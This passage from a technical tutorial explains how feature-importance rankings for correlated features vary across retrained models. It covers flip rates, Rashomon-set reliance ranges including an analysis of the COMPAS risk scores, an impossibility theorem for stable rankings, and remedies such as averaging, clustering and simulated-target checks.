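Changing only the seed is not enough to check stability, because some training procedures use no randomness. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that XGBoost without row or column sampling gave identical rankings for all 50 seeds. When they fixed the seed and trained on 50 different subsamples of the rows, the order of 45 pairs of features was unstable.

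A second batch of runs that changes only the seed, keeping the same training and test rows, shows how much of the variation comes from training. In the breast tumour data, Caraker and colleagues found that 102 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable in such a batch, compared with 162 when each seed also had its own split of the rows. They attribute the difference to the test rows, but a new split also changes the training rows.

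### Flip rates and rank correlations

The flip rate of two features is the share of pairs of retrained models that rank them in opposite orders. If $k$ of $M$ models put the first feature above the second and the rest do the reverse, it is

$$\frac{2k(M-k)}{M(M-1)}.$$

When 20 models split 15 to 5, 75 of the 190 pairs of models disagree, which is a flip rate of 39%. An even split gives the highest flip rate, which is 53% for 20 models and approaches 50% as the number of models grows. Some studies instead report the share of models in the minority, which is 25% for the 15 to 5 split. A report should state which measure it uses, because the two can differ widely. With 20 models, a minority of 10% corresponds to a flip rate of 19%.

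Twenty runs are enough to detect a pair whose order is close to random, but often too few to detect milder instability. If a tenth of all possible models reverse the order, the chance of seeing three or more reversals in 20 runs is 32%.

A single rank correlation for the whole list can hide how stable the top features are. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used 47 features to predict whether shipments of medical supplies went by air. They retrained each type of model 20 times and compared the SHAP rankings. Over all 47 features, the average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.76 to 0.79 for the random forest and the boosted trees. Yet the two tree models had the most stable top five, with an average Jaccard similarity between top-five sets of 0.76 for the forest and 0.80 for the boosted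 trees, compared with 0.38 for one of the neural networks. Most of the 47 features had almost no importance, and their order in the tree models was largely noise. The analyst should therefore report the overall correlation together with the overlap at the top and the flip rates of the pairs that affect a decision.

### Clusters that change between runs

When clusters are rebuilt in each run, they rarely have exactly the same members, so their ranks can't be compared directly. One solution is to give every feature the joint score of its cluster in that run. For any two features, the analyst then counts how often they share a cluster and, when they don't, how often each one's cluster scores higher than the other's.

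Keeping the clusters fixed across resamples would make the ranking look more stable than it is. Suppose that in the three-feature example, the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is right at the threshold for merging. In about half of the resamples, they form one cluster, which scores 1.03 and ranks above $X_3$ at 0.72. In the other half, they stay separate and score 0.27 each, so $X_3$ ranks first. If the clusters were fixed in advance, the analyst would see the same feature or cluster ranked first in nearly every resample.

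### Why equally accurate models disagree

In the three-feature example, the best linear model gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.37 each. Raising the first coefficient by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the predictions by $0.1(X_1 - X_2)$. Since the two features are nearly equal in most rows, the expected loss rises only from 0.124 to 0.126. But $X_1$ now scores 0.43 and $X_2$ scores 0.15. Shifting the coefficients the other way gives the same loss and the opposite order. A slightly different training sample can produce either model.

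The ranking needs checking even when the model is accurate. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, compared 14 ways of scoring features, including permutation importance, over repeated training and test splits of public datasets. The scores were often less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable scores.

### The range over all good models

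Retraining samples only the models that one algorithm happens to find. Fisher and colleagues instead ask how much any good model could rely on a feature. They fix a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and define the Rashomon set as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[L(f)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\text{ref}})] + \epsilon\}.$$

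Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among models in the Rashomon set, which contains the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Fisher and colleagues note that this range is wide when features are strongly correlated.

The table shows the ranges for the three-feature example, with permutation importance measured as a difference in loss. The set contains all linear models whose loss is at most 10% above the minimum.

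| Shuffled | Best model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| $X_2$ | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| $X_3$ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ jointly | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.19 |

The data barely constrain how much a good model must rely on $X_1$ alone. The range for the clustered pair is much narrower relative to its score and lies entirely above the range for $X_3$, so the pair ranks first in every model in the set.

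Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they trained flexible kernel models to predict its violence score for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They shuffled race and sex together as one group, and age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony as another. Among models with a loss at most about 10% above the reference, shuffling race and sex multiplied the loss by 1.00 to 1.56, while shuffling the other group multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61. All of these models therefore relied more on the second group than on race and sex.

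Fisher and colleagues apply these limits to COMPAS itself by assuming that some model in the set relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does, including through related variables missing from the data. They also warn that prior offences can act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between racial groups for reasons other than crime rates. A low importance score for race and sex therefore doesn't show that COMPAS treats racial groups alike.

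The exact range is difficult to find for many model classes, and Fisher and colleagues describe it as an open problem for neural networks. For simpler models, researchers can collect a large pool of near-optimal ones. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for linear and logistic models with few features, and plots each feature's lowest and highest reliance over the pool. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks features by a form of refitting importance, first using the single best tree and then using at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on one called "bank". When the best 100 trees were used instead of the single best, tau rose to 0.89 and 0.64, so a fairly small pool can correct much of the error.

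### An impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of the following properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature $j$ a higher score than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one of every two features above the other, without ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the model that scores $k$ higher. But a faithful ranking must put $k$ first for that model, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts $k$ first, the same argument applies to the other model.

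The proof does not depend on SHAP, so it also covers permutation importance. Caraker and colleagues verified it with the proof checker Lean. Its main assumption is that models with opposite orders exist, which they derive from symmetry. If exchanging $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then exchanging the two inputs of any model gives another model with the same expected loss and the opposite order. If the training algorithm also treats the two features alike and their scores are never equal, each order occurs half of the time.

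The assumption can fail if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the algorithm favours certain features by design. It can also fail if one feature has a clearly stronger effect. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and their order never became unstable. It is unclear how much stronger the effect must be. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, one of the paper's experiments gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero.

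The theorem applies if even one model gives the opposite order, however rarely training produces such a model. It therefore rules out a perfect ranking but doesn't show how often rankings flip in practice.

### How often rankings flip

To measure how stable the ranking is, Caraker and colleagues simulated 2,000 rows with 20 features in four groups of five, and trained XGBoost with 50 seeds. At a correlation of 0.9 within groups, features from the same group changed order in 48% of seed pairs, close to the 50% expected from random ordering. Features from different groups changed order in under 2% of pairs. That rate is low only when the groups differ in importance, because features from equally important groups would also change order.

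In the breast tumour data, the flip rate of worst perimeter and worst area was 48%. The table shows this pair and four others.

| Features | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

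The most correlated pairs don't have the highest flip rates, because the rate also depends on how similar the two features are in importance.

Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each. In 71 of them, at least two features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52, or 68% of the total, at least one such pair was unstable, meaning that more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Among the 43 datasets with 20 or more features, 93% had an unstable pair. One unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count, and datasets with many features have many pairs, so these figures don't mean that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

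These results are all for SHAP importance. Caraker and colleagues report only one test of permutation importance, on the tumour data, where it was much less stable than SHAP. By the same 10% criterion, 396 of the 435 pairs (91%) were unstable under permutation, compared with 180 (41%) under SHAP. Of those 180 pairs, 175 were also unstable under permutation.

They explain the gap by saying that permutation scores vary more between seeds, and they attribute this instability to correlation, but correlation can't explain all of it. By their own grouping, only about 301 of the 435 pairs lie within correlated groups, so at least 95 of the unstable pairs combine features from different groups. Many features in these data have permutation scores close to zero, as in scikit-learn's forest, so chance can decide their order even without correlation. The 91% figure is a good reason to check permutation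 rankings, but it doesn't measure the effect of correlation.

### Averaging or clustering

One remedy is to average each feature's score over many retrained models. Let $\Delta$ be the true average difference between two features' scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference across models. If the models are independent, an average over $M$ of them puts the features in the wrong order with a probability of about $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Keeping this below 5% requires

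$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Caraker and colleagues recommend 25 models as a standard choice and a pilot run of five to estimate $\Delta$ and $\sigma$. For worst perimeter and worst area, $\Delta/\sigma$ is only about 0.15, so the formula gives about 120 models. When they tested this pair, the flip rate fell from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25 and zero for averages of 50. The zero was guaranteed because they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 used all of them. By the formula, averages of 50 new models would still give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

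If two features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models can settle their order, so they should be reported as tied. Caraker and colleagues report a tie unless the average difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the models come from resamples of one dataset, the standard error needs the correction for shared training rows described earlier. A significant average difference doesn't mean that individual models agree. With 25 models and a difference exactly at the threshold, about 35% of individual models have the opposite order.

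Averaging over retrained models also leaves importance divided between correlated features. Suppose that in the three-feature example, half of the retrained models use only $X_1$ from the pair and half use only $X_2$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each score 0.98 in one half and zero in the other, so both average 0.49. $X_3$ scores 0.72 in every model, so it ranks first on average, and retraining more models makes this incorrect ranking more stable. Clustering $X_1$ and $X_2$ corrects the ranking because their joint score is 0.98 in every model.

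Clustering removes the need to order interchangeable features, but the ranking can still change if clusters gain or lose members, or if two clusters are about equally important. Keeping only one feature per cluster can also make a ranking more reproducible. *TangledFeatures*, which does this, had nearly identical SHAP rankings across bootstrap samples, while rankings from the elastic net and recursive elimination fluctuated strongly.

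Clustering and retraining work best together when the analyst is studying the learning algorithm. The analyst clusters the features, scores each cluster as a unit in every retrained model, and averages the scores. Clusters whose order remains uncertain share a rank. In an audit of one deployed model, retraining shows only whether another training run would have led to a different ranking.

### Stable but wrong

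A stable ranking can still be wrong. An alphabetical list of features, for example, has a flip rate of zero because its order never changes. Gan and colleagues therefore treat stability as a precondition for a reliable explanation, not proof of one. Resampling reveals errors that vary from run to run, but an error that recurs in every run makes the ranking look more trustworthy because the results agree.

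This kind of error occurs when the lasso selects the first of two identical columns, or when an irrelevant feature gets a positive score in a forest that also uses a useful feature correlated with it.

More data doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. Fisher and colleagues simulated a curved relation, fitted linear models to it, and built intervals for how much the true relation relies on each feature. When the curvature was strong, the intervals missed the true value too often, and increasing the sample from 400 to 800 rows generally made this worse because the intervals became narrower around a biased estimate.

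Training a different kind of model can expose such errors. In the freight data, the six models had average accuracies between 83% and 87%, but two models shared on average only about three of their top five features (mean Jaccard similarity 0.44). Balfaqih and Arief also replaced each model's top five features with their averages. This changed the predictions about four times as much as replacing random features did, so the rankings described real differences between the models.

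Another check is to add a near-copy of an important feature and repeat the analysis. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, include such a test in their reliability index, alongside tests for retraining and for shifts in the data. They argue that recording temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change its importance. Single permutation scores will usually fail this test, but a joint score should pass if the clustering puts the copy in the same group as the original.

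The most direct check uses a simulated target. The analyst keeps the real features and their correlations, and uses a known formula to generate a target from a few of them. Running the full procedure with this target shows whether it ranks the right clusters first, which retraining on the real target cannot show. The result holds only for relations similar to the simulated one, so the analyst should try several formulas, including some with interactions and some with opposite-sign effects within a cluster.
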